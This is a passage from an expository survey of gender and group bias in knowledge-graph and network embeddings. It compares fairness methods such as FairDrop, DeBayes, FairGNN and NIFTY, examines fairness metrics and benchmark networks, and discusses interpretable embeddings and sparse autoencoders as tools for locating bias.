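| Writer | 24.8% | 25.3% | 34.7% | 74.7% |
| Actor | 57.1% | 61.6% | 56.7% | 66.7% |
| Football player | 0.9% | 2.0% | 49.5% | 91.9% |
| Physicist | 1.8% | 2.0% | 26.5% | 44.0% |

Before the data were changed, the predictions stayed close to them, exceeding women's share by an average of 3 percentage points. This closeness and the large effect of changing the data both support Radstok and colleagues. But after the change, the model predicted that 92 per cent of football players were women, whereas a model that merely copied its data would have predicted about half. On average, the predictions after the change exceeded women's share in the data by 25 percentage points.

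One possible reason is that Radstok and colleagues added women who had many recorded facts and were already connected to the rest of the extract, which may have made them easier for the model to place. If so, equal numbers are not enough, because how well each group is connected also matters. Adding women also cannot correct some imbalances, such as the one among US presidents, who have all been men.

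Other researchers have found that a model's bias can differ from the bias in its data. In 2020, Styliani Bourli and Evaggelia Pitoura compared a TransE model with the frequencies in its graph and found that training had amplified the bias, according to Kraft and Usbeck. A 2022 study by Yupei Du and colleagues found that the gender ratio of an occupation in the graph did not predict the model's bias. "Animator", for example, leaned female although most of the animators in the graph were men. Yet the model's biases correlated with the gender make-up of occupations in the US census. The model may have learned this pattern from other facts about the same people.

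A more direct test is to train different models on the same data. For *Diversity matters*, Das, Guda and colleagues (2023) collected Wikidata entries for 13 populations, from Argentina to Japan, and trained both TransE and ComplEx on each. They measured bias in the data as the share of men who hold an occupation minus the share of women who do, and bias in the vectors with Fisher and colleagues' method. The rankings of occupations by bias differed greatly between the two models and overlapped little between populations. "Activist" was a mostly female occupation in the Middle Eastern data but neutral in the Western data, so a single worldwide score would describe neither region well.

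If the data alone determined the bias, the two models should have produced similar rankings. Some of the disagreement may come from Fisher and colleagues' measure, though, because Kraft and Usbeck report an earlier finding that it does not compare well between types of embedding. Radstok and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem by counting predictions, and it also shows a model's predictions departing from its data. Most plausibly, the data largely set the direction of the bias, while the model and the pattern of connections affect its size and which occupations show it most.

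A third source of bias is the language model that engineers sometimes combine with a knowledge graph. It brings associations from its own training text, and correcting the graph would not remove them. *Model-Agnostic Bias Measurement in Link Prediction* (2023) found that gender bias in occupation predictions tended to be higher in these combined systems than in models that used the graph alone.

A model that copied accurate data perfectly could still mislead. A graph that lists only men as US presidents is correct, but a system that used it to predict who could become president would wrongly rule out women. Kraft and Usbeck therefore accept knowledge graphs as records of historical facts but consider them unfit for inferring people's characteristics.

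## Methods for fairer graph learning and how they compare

Fairwalk changes the random walks used to learn a network's vectors. Many later methods also try to keep group membership out of the vectors, or at least out of decisions based on them. In *A Survey on Fairness for Machine Learning on Graphs*, Laclau, Largeron and Choudhary (2022) describe 30 methods from 2019 to early 2023. They sort them by whether they change the network before training, change what the model optimises during training, or edit the results afterwards.

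Other surveys divide the field differently. *Fairness Amidst Non-IID Graph Data* (Zhang, Weiss and colleagues, 2022) separates methods that protect groups from methods that protect individuals. A survey of graph mining by Dong and colleagues distinguishes five ideas of fairness and six families of technique. *Fairness-Aware Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) covers only graph neural networks and sorts the measures by whether they apply to the whole network, a person's neighbourhood, the vectors or the predictions. *Fairness in Graph Learning Augmented with Machine Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) considers fairness when engineers combine graph learning with other techniques, such as training across several organisations.

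Even the division by timing is less firm than it looks, because reviewers put the same methods in different places:

| Method | What it does | Laclau and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairEGM | Imitates the effect of adding or reweighting links | During training | Before training |
| UGE | Learns as if links did not depend on the sensitive attribute | During training | Before training |
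| FairGNN | Trains against an adversary | During training | After training |

Both surveys classify one method, a set of filters by Bose and Hamilton, as "after training". Users do switch the filters on after training, but the filters and the vectors are trained together, so the method is not simply an edit to existing vectors. This distinction matters to an engineer who has only finished vectors and cannot retrain them.

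### Measuring segregation in the network

The simplest measure of how far a network divides by group is the homophily ratio, the share of links that join members of the same group. The assortativity coefficient corrects this ratio for unequal group sizes:

r = (Σ e_ii − Σ a_i²) / (1 − Σ a_i²)

Here e_ii is the share of links that join two members of group i, and a_i is group i's share of all link ends. The numerator is the excess of same-group links over chance, and the denominator is the largest possible excess. In the earlier example, two trios of friends are joined only by the friendship between Cleo and Dan. Six of the seven links join friends in the same trio, and each trio has half the link ends, so r is (0.86 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.71.

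Laclau and colleagues explain that r is 1 when every link stays within a group, 0 in a fair network and −1 when every link crosses between groups. Chen and colleagues print the same formula but write that r = 0 means every link crosses, which is incorrect. If all links run between two groups, Σ e_ii is 0 and Σ a_i² is 0.5, so r is −1. When r is 0, people link across groups as often as chance would predict. The minimum is −1 only for two groups; with three equal groups, r cannot fall below −0.5.

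Laclau and colleagues give link counts and coefficients for common test networks, including these:

| Network | Attribute | Links within a group | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z, part of a Slovak social network | Region | 95% | 0.87 |
| American political blogs | Party | 91% | 0.81 |
| NBA basketball players on Twitter | American or foreign | 61% | 0.22 |
| Facebook friends | Gender | 53% | 0.09 |

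They suggest using the Facebook network as a check. Its links hardly depend on gender, so a fairness method should change little there.

For single neighbourhoods, Chen and colleagues use entropy, a measure of how evenly a person's neighbours divide among the groups:

F = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

With two groups, F is 1 for an even split and 0 if all the neighbours belong to one group. Cleo, who has two friends in the same trio and one outside it, scores 0.92, as does Dan. The other four score 0, so the network's average is 0.31.

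Under this measure, only an evenly split neighbourhood counts as fair, which is questionable when groups differ in size. If 90 per cent of people belong to one group and everyone links at random, a typical neighbourhood has a 90:10 mix and scores only 0.47, although it carries no information about the person at its centre.

### One name for several measures

Researchers commonly report ΔEO, a symbol that Chen and colleagues use for both the gap in equal opportunity and the gap in the stricter equality of odds. Choice C in the earlier hiring example has a ΔEO of 0 for equal opportunity and 0.33 for equality of odds.

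The numerator of r, also known as modularity, has been interpreted in two ways. A method called FLIP is designed to lower it in the friendships that a system predicts. Laclau and colleagues discuss this goal in terms of homophily, while Dong and colleagues list it as "popularity fairness", reasoning that it brings less popular groups into contact with others. But modularity depends on links within groups, not on how popular a group is, so two equally popular groups that never mix would have a very high score.

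The printed formula for attribute leakage does not match its description. Laclau and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both describe a weighted average of AUC scores, with 0.5 as the ideal, but the formula divides each group's score by the number of people in the group. Two groups of 1,000 people, each with an AUC of 0.5, would get 0.001 instead of 0.5, so code that follows the formula rather than the description will produce meaningless results.

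### Removing or adding links

FairDrop, by Spinelli and colleagues, hides some of the links from the model during training, and hides links within a group more often than links between groups. It decides by randomised response, a technique that gives the true answer to a yes-or-no question with a probability somewhat above a half. Here the question is whether a link joins different groups, and FairDrop keeps the link if the randomised answer is yes:

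P(keep a link between groups) = ½ + δ

P(keep a link within a group) = ½ − δ

The engineer sets FairDrop's parameter δ between 0 and ½. At 0, FairDrop hides half of all links regardless of group, and at ½ it hides every link between members of the same group. It chooses which links to hide again at each training step, so unless δ is ½, the model eventually trains on most of the network.

If a share s of the links is within groups, FairDrop balances links within and between groups when δ = s − ½. Each step then uses a share 2s(1 − s) of all links, which shrinks as the network becomes more segregated. For the political blogs, s is 0.906, so δ would have to be 0.406. Each step would use about 1,430 of the 15,203 links within a party and the same number of the 1,575 links between parties, or 17 per cent of all links. For Pokec-z, the figure is 9 per cent.

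According to Laclau and colleagues, FairDrop reduced leakage on the usual test networks with a negligible loss of accuracy. They also point out that every method that acts before training has a weakness, because the model trained afterward can still recover the attribute. FairDrop balances the number of links within and between groups, but the remaining links within a group still show who belongs together.

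Other methods add links. Adding five friendships between the trios would give each of the six friends two friends on each side, and would take the network from seven links to twelve. In a larger network, balancing one person's neighbourhood can unbalance another's, because each new link changes two neighbourhoods. Chen and colleagues note that finding an exact solution is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Methods such as the one in their 2022 paper on neighbourhoods therefore use approximations.

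### A biased prior that disappears after training

DeBayes, the method that Buyl and De Bie illustrated with political blogs, gives the model the group pattern in advance so that the vectors need not contain it. It builds on an embedding method that combines a prior, which is the probability of a link before the vectors are considered, with the distance between the two people's vectors. Laclau and colleagues explain that the ordinary prior reflects only how many links each person has, while the DeBayes prior also reflects how many of those links go to each group.

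Suppose a woman has eight female and two male friends in a network with 100 other women and 100 men. If everyone else is equally popular, the ordinary prior gives her a 5 per cent chance of a link with anyone. She has more links with women than that predicts, and training can account for the difference only by moving her vector towards theirs. The DeBayes prior gives 8 per cent for women and 2 per cent for men, so training doesn't need to move her vector to account for the difference.

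The system returns to the ordinary prior when it later makes recommendations. The table shows why this is necessary. In its example, two candidates, one female and one male, have vectors equally close to the vector of the woman receiving recommendations, and this closeness doubles the odds of a link.

| Prior used for recommendations | Probability for the woman | Probability for the man |
|---|---|---|
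| DeBayes prior | 14.8% | 3.9% |
| Ordinary prior | 9.5% | 9.5% |

The prior accounts only for how many women she knows, so the vectors still have to encode which ones. If all eight belong to the same sports club, the vectors of the club's members will end up close together. A classifier that learns where the women's clubs lie could then recover her gender.

### Filters that users can combine

Bose and Hamilton (2019), in *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings*, imagine a button that tells a film service to ignore the user's gender. One user might press it, another might also want to hide their age, and a third might not care. Ten attributes give 1,023 combinations to hide, too many to train a separate model for each.

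They therefore train one filter per attribute. A filter is a small neural network that takes a vector and returns another of the same length. For a user u who wants to hide a set S of attributes, the system averages the outputs of the relevant filters:

vector for u = (1 / |S|) × Σ f_k(z_u), summed over the attributes k in S

Here z_u is the user's original vector and f_k is the filter for attribute k. Much as in the adversarial method for text, the filters and vectors are trained against adversaries, one per attribute, and the two sides are updated in turn. At each step the program picks S at random, including each attribute with probability one half, so that the filters learn to work in combination.

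The averaging step needs this training because averaging the outputs of separate filters can restore the information each one removed. Suppose a vector has one coordinate for gender and one for age. If the gender filter deletes only the gender coordinate and the age filter deletes only the age coordinate, the average of their outputs keeps each coordinate at half its original value, so it still reveals both attributes.

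The formula also limits users' choice. If the gender filter hides gender perfectly when used alone, its average output is the same for women and men. If the combination of both filters also hides gender perfectly, the age filter's average output must be the same for women and men too. By the theorem behind LEACE, no linear classifier could then recover gender from the age filter's output. So with perfect training, a user who asks to hide only their age would also lose any gender information that a linear model could use. In practice the filters are imperfect, so the effect may be partial.

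Bose and Hamilton prove that the information about a hidden attribute falls to zero as the weight on the adversaries grows without limit, provided the networks are large enough and training reaches its optimum. They acknowledge that this alone is not enough, since a filter that returns the same vector for everybody also removes all the information. The practical question is how much accuracy is lost for a given reduction in that information. To measure the information that remained, they trained a new classifier of the same size as the adversary, as Elazar and Goldberg had done for text.

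Two of their three test networks show only indirectly how the method would treat personal characteristics. In Freebase, a knowledge graph, the "sensitive" attributes were the three most common labels, such as award nominee. Reddit publishes no personal details, so the researchers treated participation in certain discussion communities as the attribute. Only MovieLens, with about a million film ratings, had users' gender, age and occupation.

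Bose and Hamilton note that hiding two attributes separately does not hide their combination. For example, a coordinate could be 1 for young women and older men and −1 for older women and young men. If all four groups are the same size, the coordinate reveals nothing about gender or age alone, but anyone who also knows a user's age can work out their gender.

Reviewers disagree about whether any method besides the filters can handle several attributes at once. Laclau and colleagues say only the filters can, while Zhang and colleagues list several other methods, including Fairwalk and DeBayes. The answer depends partly on whether handling several attributes means running with more than one, hiding each of them, or letting every user choose which ones to hide.

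### When most people's groups are unknown

All these methods require group labels, which users often don't provide. Laclau and colleagues expect the problem to grow because of European data-protection law. FairGNN, published by Enyan Dai and Suhang Wang in 2021, needs labels for only some of the people. It estimates the missing labels and trains an adversary to predict the estimated attribute from the vectors a graph neural network produces. According to Zhang and colleagues, a further constraint makes the training more stable.

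Whether estimates are good enough depends on how they go wrong. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and each estimate is right with probability q, regardless of the decision a person receives. Then:

gap between estimated groups = (2q − 1) × gap between true groups

If 80 per cent of the estimates are right, a true gap of 0.20 appears as 0.12, but closing the estimated gap would also close the true one.

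An estimator that relies on homophily to infer people's groups will mostly mislabel those whose friends belong to another group. If a system treats these people worse than other members of their own group, the estimated labels can hide the difference. Laclau and colleagues raise a related concern that most methods for filling in missing attributes assume strong homophily, so they may reinforce bias already in the data.

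FairGKD, a 2024 method that Luo and colleagues describe, trains without demographic labels. It builds on the observation that graph neural networks trained on only part of the data, such as the features without the links, tend to be fairer but less accurate. The method trains several such models and combines them into a "teacher", whose outputs guide the training of the final model.

The observation behind FairGKD may not hold for every network. In the network of six friends, the links alone can separate the trios, so leaving out the features would not help. FairGKD trains without demographic labels, but an engineer still needs them for at least a sample of people to audit the result.

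### Flipping the attribute

Counterfactual fairness requires that a decision stay the same if the person had belonged to another group. NIFTY, by Chirag Agarwal and colleagues (2021), turns this into a training rule for graph neural networks. It makes a copy of the network in which everyone's sensitive attribute has the opposite value, then penalises the model for differences between a person's two vectors:

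total error = prediction error + λ × average distance between z_i and z_i′

Here z_i is a person's vector in the original network, z_i′ is their vector in the copy, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The corresponding unfairness score is the percentage of people whose predicted label changes when the attribute changes.

An engineer can get an unfairness score of zero by deleting the sensitive attribute from the data, because the test then has nothing to flip and no prediction changes. But if friends mostly belong to the same group, message passing can still reveal a person's group through their links, and features such as occupation may reveal it too. A score of zero therefore shows only that the model does not use the recorded attribute directly.

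Jing Ma and colleagues (2022) addressed this objection with a method that, according to Dong and colleagues, also changes the attributes of neighbours and allows for the attribute's effects on other features and on the links. This is closer to the original idea but much harder to compute. Even 30 people can be assigned to two groups in more than a billion ways, so the method uses approximations. It also depends on a causal model of how, for example, gender affects friendships, and researchers rarely know the true model.

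### Treating similar people alike

Individual fairness ignores groups and requires that similar people receive similar results. Dong and colleagues state it as a limit on how far apart two results can be:

D(f(i), f(j)) ≤ L × d(i, j)

The distance d measures how different two people are before the decision, D measures how different their results are, and L is a constant. Zhang and colleagues argue that comparing individuals this way catches unfairness that group measures miss. For example, a bank could approve the qualified applicants in one group and the same share of applicants, chosen at random, in another. The approval rates would match, but comparing similar applicants would show that some were treated differently.

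InFoRM, by Jian Kang and colleagues (2020), adds up the squared differences between people's results, weighted by how similar the people are. It can correct the network, the model or the results. The outcome depends on the definition of similarity, and a definition based on links can work against group fairness. Suppose an employer can interview two of the six friends and counts friends as similar:

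| Invited | Sum of squared differences over the links | Gap between the trios' interview rates |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 2 | 0.67 |
| Ana and Eva | 4 | 0 |

Under this definition, individual fairness favours inviting two people from the same trio, while demographic parity requires one from each. The conflict might disappear if the employer defined similarity by qualifications instead. FairOT, a method that repairs the network before training, lets the engineer choose how to balance the two aims.

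A later method, REDRESS, ranks everyone by similarity to a given person before and after the model runs, and encourages the two rankings to agree. This avoids comparing distances on different scales.

One common measure of individual fairness, consistency, compares each person's result with the results of their k nearest neighbours. Laclau et al. and Dong et al. both print a formula that subtracts the sum of the neighbours' results instead of their average. With five neighbours, a system that gave everyone a result of 1 would score 0.2 instead of a perfect 1. Luo et al. use a second version, which weights each pair by similarity and does not have this error.

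### Fair vectors and fair links

Reviewers also disagree about whether hiding an attribute in each person's vector makes recommended friendships fair. Laclau and colleagues cite a proof by Peizhao Li and colleagues that fair vectors guarantee demographic parity in link prediction. Zhang and colleagues warn that such methods may not work for links, because the methods treat people one at a time and a link involves two people.

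Both can be right, because the proof requires vectors that contain no information about the attribute, and real methods only make it hard for some classifiers to find. The example used earlier for LEACE shows how large the difference can be. A linear classifier could not tell the men's vectors, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), from the women's, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Now let a system recommend a friendship when the dot product of two vectors is above 1:

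| Pair | Possible dot products | Share recommended, if vectors are equally common |
|---|---|---|
| Two men | 2 or −2 | 50% |
| Two women | 2 or −2 | 50% |
| A man and a woman | 0 | 0% |

An auditor who tested vectors one at a time with a linear classifier would find no leakage, even though the system never recommends a friendship between a man and a woman.

Even perfectly debiased vectors would guarantee only demographic parity, not equal opportunity. A service that recommends contacts should therefore measure bias in its recommendations as well as in its vectors.

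The problem is smaller for films, which have no gender. If a user's vector contains no information about the user's gender, and the score depends on the user only through that vector, the recommendations cannot depend on the user's gender. Bose and Hamilton make this argument for their filters, and it is a good reason to think their method suits recommending items better than recommending people.

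### Side effects of other techniques

Large networks take a lot of computation to process, and engineers use several techniques to reduce this computation or protect privacy. Luo and colleagues collect evidence that some of these techniques also affect fairness.

Graph condensation replaces a large network with a small artificial one for training. Models trained on networks condensed by two methods, GCond and DosCond, were about as accurate overall as models trained on the originals, but the accuracy gap between advantaged and disadvantaged groups was considerably larger. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed this harm. In federated learning, several organisations train models on their own data and a server combines the models. Luo and colleagues warn that this can pass on and amplify the separate models' biases.

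Graph contrastive learning and splitting a large network into parts also seem to help. Contrastive learning trains a model to give the same person similar vectors in altered copies of the network. It had a smaller accuracy gap between people with many links and people with few than ordinary graph neural networks did. Splitting the network can limit the influence of the best-connected people.

Dong and colleagues give "degree-related fairness" its own category because models often work less well for people with few links, but Chen and colleagues call it problematic to use the number of links as the sensitive attribute. A person with few friends may get poor recommendations because the system has little data about them. This is a fault in the service, but it differs from discrimination by gender or race, and a method that corrects one may do nothing about the other.

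### Test networks that share a name

Researchers need results on the same data to compare two methods. The surveys show that this is hard because one name can refer to different networks or different versions of a network. Each table cell gives the number of nodes and links.

| Name | Laclau and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 4,039; 88,234 | 1,034; 26,749 | 22,470; 171,002 |
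| LastFM | 7,624; 27,806 | 49,900; 518,647 | not listed |
| Pokec-z | 67,797; 617,958 | 67,797; 882,765 | 67,797; 882,765 |
| NBA | 400; 10,621 | 403; 10,621 | 403; 16,570 |
| German | not listed | 1,000; 21,742 | 1,000; 22,242 |
| Recidivism | not listed | 18,876; 311,870 | 18,876; 321,308 |

Two papers that report results "on Facebook" may have used different kinds of network. Two of the Facebook networks link friends, while the one with 22,470 nodes links official pages. Similarly, one LastFM network links users who follow each other, and the other links users to artists.

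The differences for German and Recidivism, 500 and 9,438 links, have a more benign explanation. Each is exactly half the number of nodes in its network, as would happen if every person were linked to themselves and each such link counted as half. Zhang and colleagues also list a separate "Bail" network with 18,876 nodes and 311,870 links, which is almost certainly Recidivism without the self-links.

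German, Recidivism (or Bail) and a third network, Credit, have a more serious weakness. Zhang and colleagues report that Agarwal and colleagues built all three from tables with one row per person. The links connect bank clients, defendants or borrowers with similar records, whether or not they know each other, so Chen and colleagues list the three as similarity graphs.

In such a network, message passing mostly averages a person's record with records that already resemble it. Homophily also depends on how similar two records must be before the researcher links them. A method that removes links within a group may lower the measured gap, but this is weak evidence that it would do so in networks where people chose their contacts. A simple control would be to run an ordinary fairness method on the original table, without links. If it did equally well, the graph would have added nothing to the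 test.

Chen and colleagues propose the opposite control, which removes the features and keeps the links. Features often correlate with the sensitive attribute, so a method that seems to correct bias in the links may instead be correcting bias in the features. Replacing each node's features with random numbers, or with vectors from a method such as node2vec, would separate the two effects. They say it is an open question how well existing methods perform in this setting.

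Even in networks with genuine links, the attribute treated as sensitive, such as a user's region in Pokec or a paper's subject in Cora, is often a substitute for one that matters. These data can show whether a method hides a label, but not whether women or ethnic minorities would benefit from it.

### Why published rankings are weak evidence

Most of the comparisons in the surveys come from papers that introduced the winning method, and the surveys repeat these results without retesting them. In tests run by their own developers, CrossWalk did better than Fairwalk, and NIFTY beat its competitors by a large margin. HM-EIICT, a link-prediction method presented as a way to reduce bias, has even less support, because its developers measured only its accuracy, as Laclau and colleagues point out.

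Comparing gaps without accuracy is also misleading, because a system that gives everyone the same answer has no gap between groups but is useless. FairEGM achieved better demographic parity than Fairwalk on three standard networks, but predicted links less well than a plain graph neural network. Most methods have a setting, such as δ in FairDrop or λ in NIFTY, that trades accuracy for a smaller gap. A fair comparison would vary this setting and measure each method's gap at the same accuracy.

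Chance can account for sizeable differences on small networks. Suppose a researcher tests a model on 100 of the 400 basketball players, 50 from each group, and the model gives a favourable prediction to about half of them. The difference between the two rates then has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.10

A method could appear to reduce the gap by 10 percentage points just because different players were in the test set. With 10,000 people in each group, which a network the size of Pokec-z allows, the standard error of the gap falls to 0.7 points.

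Because researchers report the size of the gap without its sign, chance also makes fair systems look unfair. With a standard error of 10 points, a model with no true gap would show an average gap of about 8 points. The equal opportunity gap is even noisier because it uses only the qualified people in each group. Chance also inflates measures that report the largest difference among many groups, and the effect grows with the number of groups. On a network as small as the NBA one, a reported improvement of a few points means little unless the researchers repeated the experiment on many splits of the data and published the spread of results.

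## Interpretable embeddings as a way to locate bias

WEAT can detect a gender association in a set of vectors, and a classifier can recover people's gender from them, but neither method identifies which part of a vector holds the information. Researchers have therefore built embeddings whose coordinates each have a meaning a person can understand. An auditor could search these embeddings for a coordinate that represents gender or ethnicity.

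### Why ordinary coordinates have no meaning

Word2vec and GloVe learn from dot products, which stay the same when all the vectors are rotated together. For example, (0.60, 0.80) and (0.80, 0.60) have a dot product of 0.96. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (−0.14, 0.99) and (0.14, 0.99), whose dot product is also 0.96. Training therefore doesn't tie concepts to particular axes, and a concept such as gender usually ends up spread over many coordinates. Bolukbasi and colleagues had to compute a gender direction because they couldn't read gender from a single coordinate.

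*SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) lists the words with the most extreme values on the coordinates that matter most for "mathematics". One list from GloVe was "intelligence, government, foreign, security", and one from word2vec was "leukemia, enterprises, wingspan, info, booker". The paper also reports a word intrusion test, in which crowd workers saw the four highest-scoring words on a coordinate and one low-scoring word, and had to find the odd one out. They succeeded for 23 per cent of GloVe's coordinates and 26 per cent of word2vec's, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

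### Sparse word vectors

People usually describe a thing by a few properties it has, not by the countless ones it lacks. SPINE imitates this by turning each 300-number vector into 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1, most of them close to 0. It uses an autoencoder, a network that converts its input into another form and then tries to rebuild the input from it:

encoder: z = f(x W_e + b_e)

decoder: x̃ = z W_o + b_o

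Here x is the original vector, z is the readable one and x̃ is the reconstruction. The function f replaces negative numbers with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1. Training minimises

average |x − x̃|² + λ₁ Σ max(0, ρ_h − ρ\*)² + λ₂ × average of Σ z_h (1 − z_h), with both sums over the coordinates h

The first term of the loss preserves the information in the original vector. The second penalises any coordinate whose average value over all words, ρ_h, exceeds a target ρ\*, which the researchers set at 0.15. The third pushes each value towards 0 or 1. Without it, a coordinate with a target of 0.5 could give four words the value 0.5 each and so fail to distinguish between them. Values of 1, 1, 0 and 0 have the same average and incur no penalty.

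After this conversion, workers found the odd word for 68 per cent of the coordinates made from GloVe and 75 per cent of those made from word2vec. The vectors' correlation with human ratings of word similarity fell slightly, from 0.67 to 0.65 for GloVe and from 0.68 to 0.63 for word2vec, but results on several classification tasks improved.

An auditor can look up a word's active coordinates and read the words that rank highest on each. For "internet", the top words on one coordinate include "browser", "app" and "downloads", and those on another include "hacker", "spam" and "pornographic". A lookup for "nurse" might find a coordinate where words for women rank highest. Subramanian and colleagues tested readability and performance on ordinary language tasks, but not social bias. Even if an auditor found such a coordinate, deleting it might not remove the association, because other coordinates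 might also carry it.

### Axes defined by opposite words

An auditor who already knows what to look for can choose the axes in advance. Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues (2020), in *The POLAR Framework*, borrowed the idea from the psychologist Charles Osgood, who asked people to rate concepts on scales between opposites. They took 1,468 pairs of antonyms, such as "hot" and "cold", and subtracted one vector in each pair from the other to get an axis a_i. A word's new coordinates E_i are the amounts of each axis that add up to its original vector w:

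E₁a₁ + E₂a₂ + … + E_N a_N = w

When there are more axes than the original 300 dimensions, many sets of amounts would reproduce the word's original vector, so POLAR uses the set with the smallest sum of squares.

In a preliminary example from Mathew and colleagues, "nurse" scores −3.834 on the axis between men and women, on the women's side. They give no scores for other occupations, so readers cannot tell whether −3.834 is large. They also acknowledge that biases in the original vectors carry over to the interpretable ones.

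POLAR's coordinates need care because they differ from the projections used for the gender direction. Suppose the man–woman axis is (1, 0), with "man" at the positive end, and the strong–weak axis and the vector for some job are both (0.6, 0.8). The job's projection on the man–woman axis is 0.6, a clear lean towards men. Its POLAR coordinates are 0 on that axis and 1 on strong–weak, because the strong–weak axis alone reproduces the vector. The lean towards men is still in the vector but now appears under "strong". A score near zero is therefore weak evidence that a word is neutral, and adding or removing other axes can change the score.

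*WordBias*, a visual tool by Ghai, Hoque and Mueller (2021), avoids this problem by scoring each axis separately. It compares a word's distances from two groups' average vectors, as Garg and colleagues did for occupations. It shows axes for gender, race, religion, age and wealth side by side, and a user can select an end on each of several axes to see which words lean towards all the selected ends. In the Google News vectors, "thugs", "gun" and "hoodlums" leaned towards Black, Muslim and male, while "career", "brilliant" and "superb" leaned towards young, Christian and male.

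The tool's lists contain words in the top quarter of those leaning towards each selected group. If half the words leaned each way on every axis and the axes were unrelated, an eighth of the vocabulary would qualify on each axis and one word in 512 on three axes, or about 98 words in 50,000. The tool will therefore nearly always list some words, so the evidence of bias is which words it lists. Because it combines separate axes, it cannot find a stereotype that applies to Black women but not to Black people or women in general. Ghai and colleagues add that a word can rank high on an axis where almost all scores are negligible, so users should check the raw scores too.

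### Sparse autoencoders for language models

A language model computes an internal vector for every token it reads. A sparse autoencoder breaks these vectors into readable parts, much as SPINE does for word vectors:

encoder: a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

decoder: x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

A common form of the loss is

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ a_i

The readable vector a has more coordinates than x. Researchers call these coordinates features. The function σ keeps the features from going negative, and the penalty λ keeps most of them at zero.

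*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a 65,536-feature autoencoder that the company Goodfire had trained on Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B. Another language model labels each feature by comparing ten phrases that activate it with ten that do not. A document's vector contains each feature's highest value across the document's tokens.

To look for bias in a collection of texts, the researchers searched for pairs of features that occur together unusually often. They measured this with normalised pointwise mutual information (PMI), which divides the PMI of features i and j by −log P(i, j), where P(i, j) is the share of texts that contain both. The result is 0 if two features occur together as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always occur together. The researchers kept pairs that scored above 0.6 and had labels with different meanings,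 which excluded obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet".

In 5,000 comments from CivilComments, a collection of online comments, autoencoder features for offensive language occurred together with features for race, gender and religion. Checking the comments with a language model confirmed most of these links. Pairs found with the autoencoder generally had stronger confirmed correlations than those proposed by a language model given the comments directly or by a statistical topic model. The researchers also planted ten texts with artificial patterns, such as conservative views on economics in an academic tone, among 990 others. The autoencoder recovered the patterns, but the language model found them only in some orderings of the texts.

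The threshold is strict, however. Suppose that out of 5,000 comments, 100 are about a religion and 100 are offensive. Two comments would be expected to be both by chance, but the pair reaches 0.6 only if at least 38 are. If 20 comments about the religion were offensive, ten times the number expected, the pair would not make the list.

Some of the features an auditor would most want may also be missing. Only 61,521 of the 65,536 features had descriptions, and Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because Goodfire removed many harmful ones.

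The features may help with cases like the article on discrimination in astronomy that lowered Brunet and colleagues' bias score. When Jiang and colleagues searched for "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a text about loops, while the features returned one that repeated itself. The researchers did not test whether features could separate texts that stereotype from texts about stereotyping in the same way. If they could, audits of a corpus would improve considerably.

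### Gender in a model trained on novels

Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, trained a small language model on 37 novels by ten women, from Fanny Burney to George Eliot, so that they would know exactly what its training data contained. They then trained a sparse autoencoder for each of the model's eight layers. Each autoencoder kept only the 50 most active features at a time, so its loss needed only the reconstruction error.

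The researchers wrote 665 short prompts and labelled them with 11 concepts, including female, male, family, marriage, wealth and love. They kept features that responded strongly to between 5 and 150 prompts and measured how well each feature ranked prompts with a concept above prompts without it. This measure, average precision, is 1 for a perfect ranking. The number of selective features rose from 4 in the first layer to 147 in the seventh.

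The six best features in the study all detected "male", the best of them with a precision of 0.74. More features had "female" as their main concept (121, against 74 for "male"), but they usually responded to other concepts too. Features for gender, family and marriage overlapped in every layer. In the later layers, marriage was closely linked to wealth and society but only weakly to love. Mahran and Simbeck point out that this fits the novels, in which marriage is often an economic matter.

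Some of the overlap may come from the prompts. The researchers labelled "His wife" as male, female and marriage, so any feature that responds to the word "wife" would appear to link women with marriage. They acknowledge that the results depend on the concepts they chose. Running the same prompts through a model trained on different books would help separate the effect of the novels from that of the labels.

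### No test of cause and effect

None of these studies shows that a readable dimension causes biased output. Jiang and colleagues came closest, though the pattern they studied has nothing to do with social groups. They found that in the training data of the chatbot Tulu-3, answers to mathematical prompts were more likely to include the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tests with new prompts showed that Tulu-3 had learned this pattern and also used the phrase for some coding questions when they had several parts and a named character. But the experiment changed the prompts, not the features inside the model.

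A direct test would set a gender feature to zero while the model generates text and check whether stereotyped output falls more than when a random feature of similar strength is removed. The test would also need a control run that passes the vectors through the autoencoder without removing a feature, because reconstruction alone can change the output. In the last layer of Mahran and Simbeck's model, the reconstructed vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.83 with the originals.

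### Node vectors matched to communities

The coordinates of DeepWalk and node2vec are as hard to read as those of word2vec. Piaggesi, Khosla and colleagues (2023), in *DINE*, give them meaning by linking each one to a part of the network. For two linked people u and v, they measure how much coordinate d helps to predict the link:

μ_d(u, v) = (1/D) Σ u_q v_q − (1/(D − 1)) Σ u_q v_q

The first sum covers all D coordinates and the second leaves out d. The links with positive μ_d form the part of the network that coordinate d explains.

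Suppose the six friends from the earlier example have these vectors: Ana and Ben (1, 0), Cleo (0.9, 0.3), Dan (0.3, 0.9), and Eva and Finn (0, 1). The first coordinate explains the three friendships in the first trio, the second explains the three in the other trio, and neither explains the friendship between Cleo and Dan. Rotating all six vectors by 45 degrees leaves every dot product the same, but the first coordinate then explains nothing and the second explains the five friendships that involve Cleo or Dan, which come from both trios.

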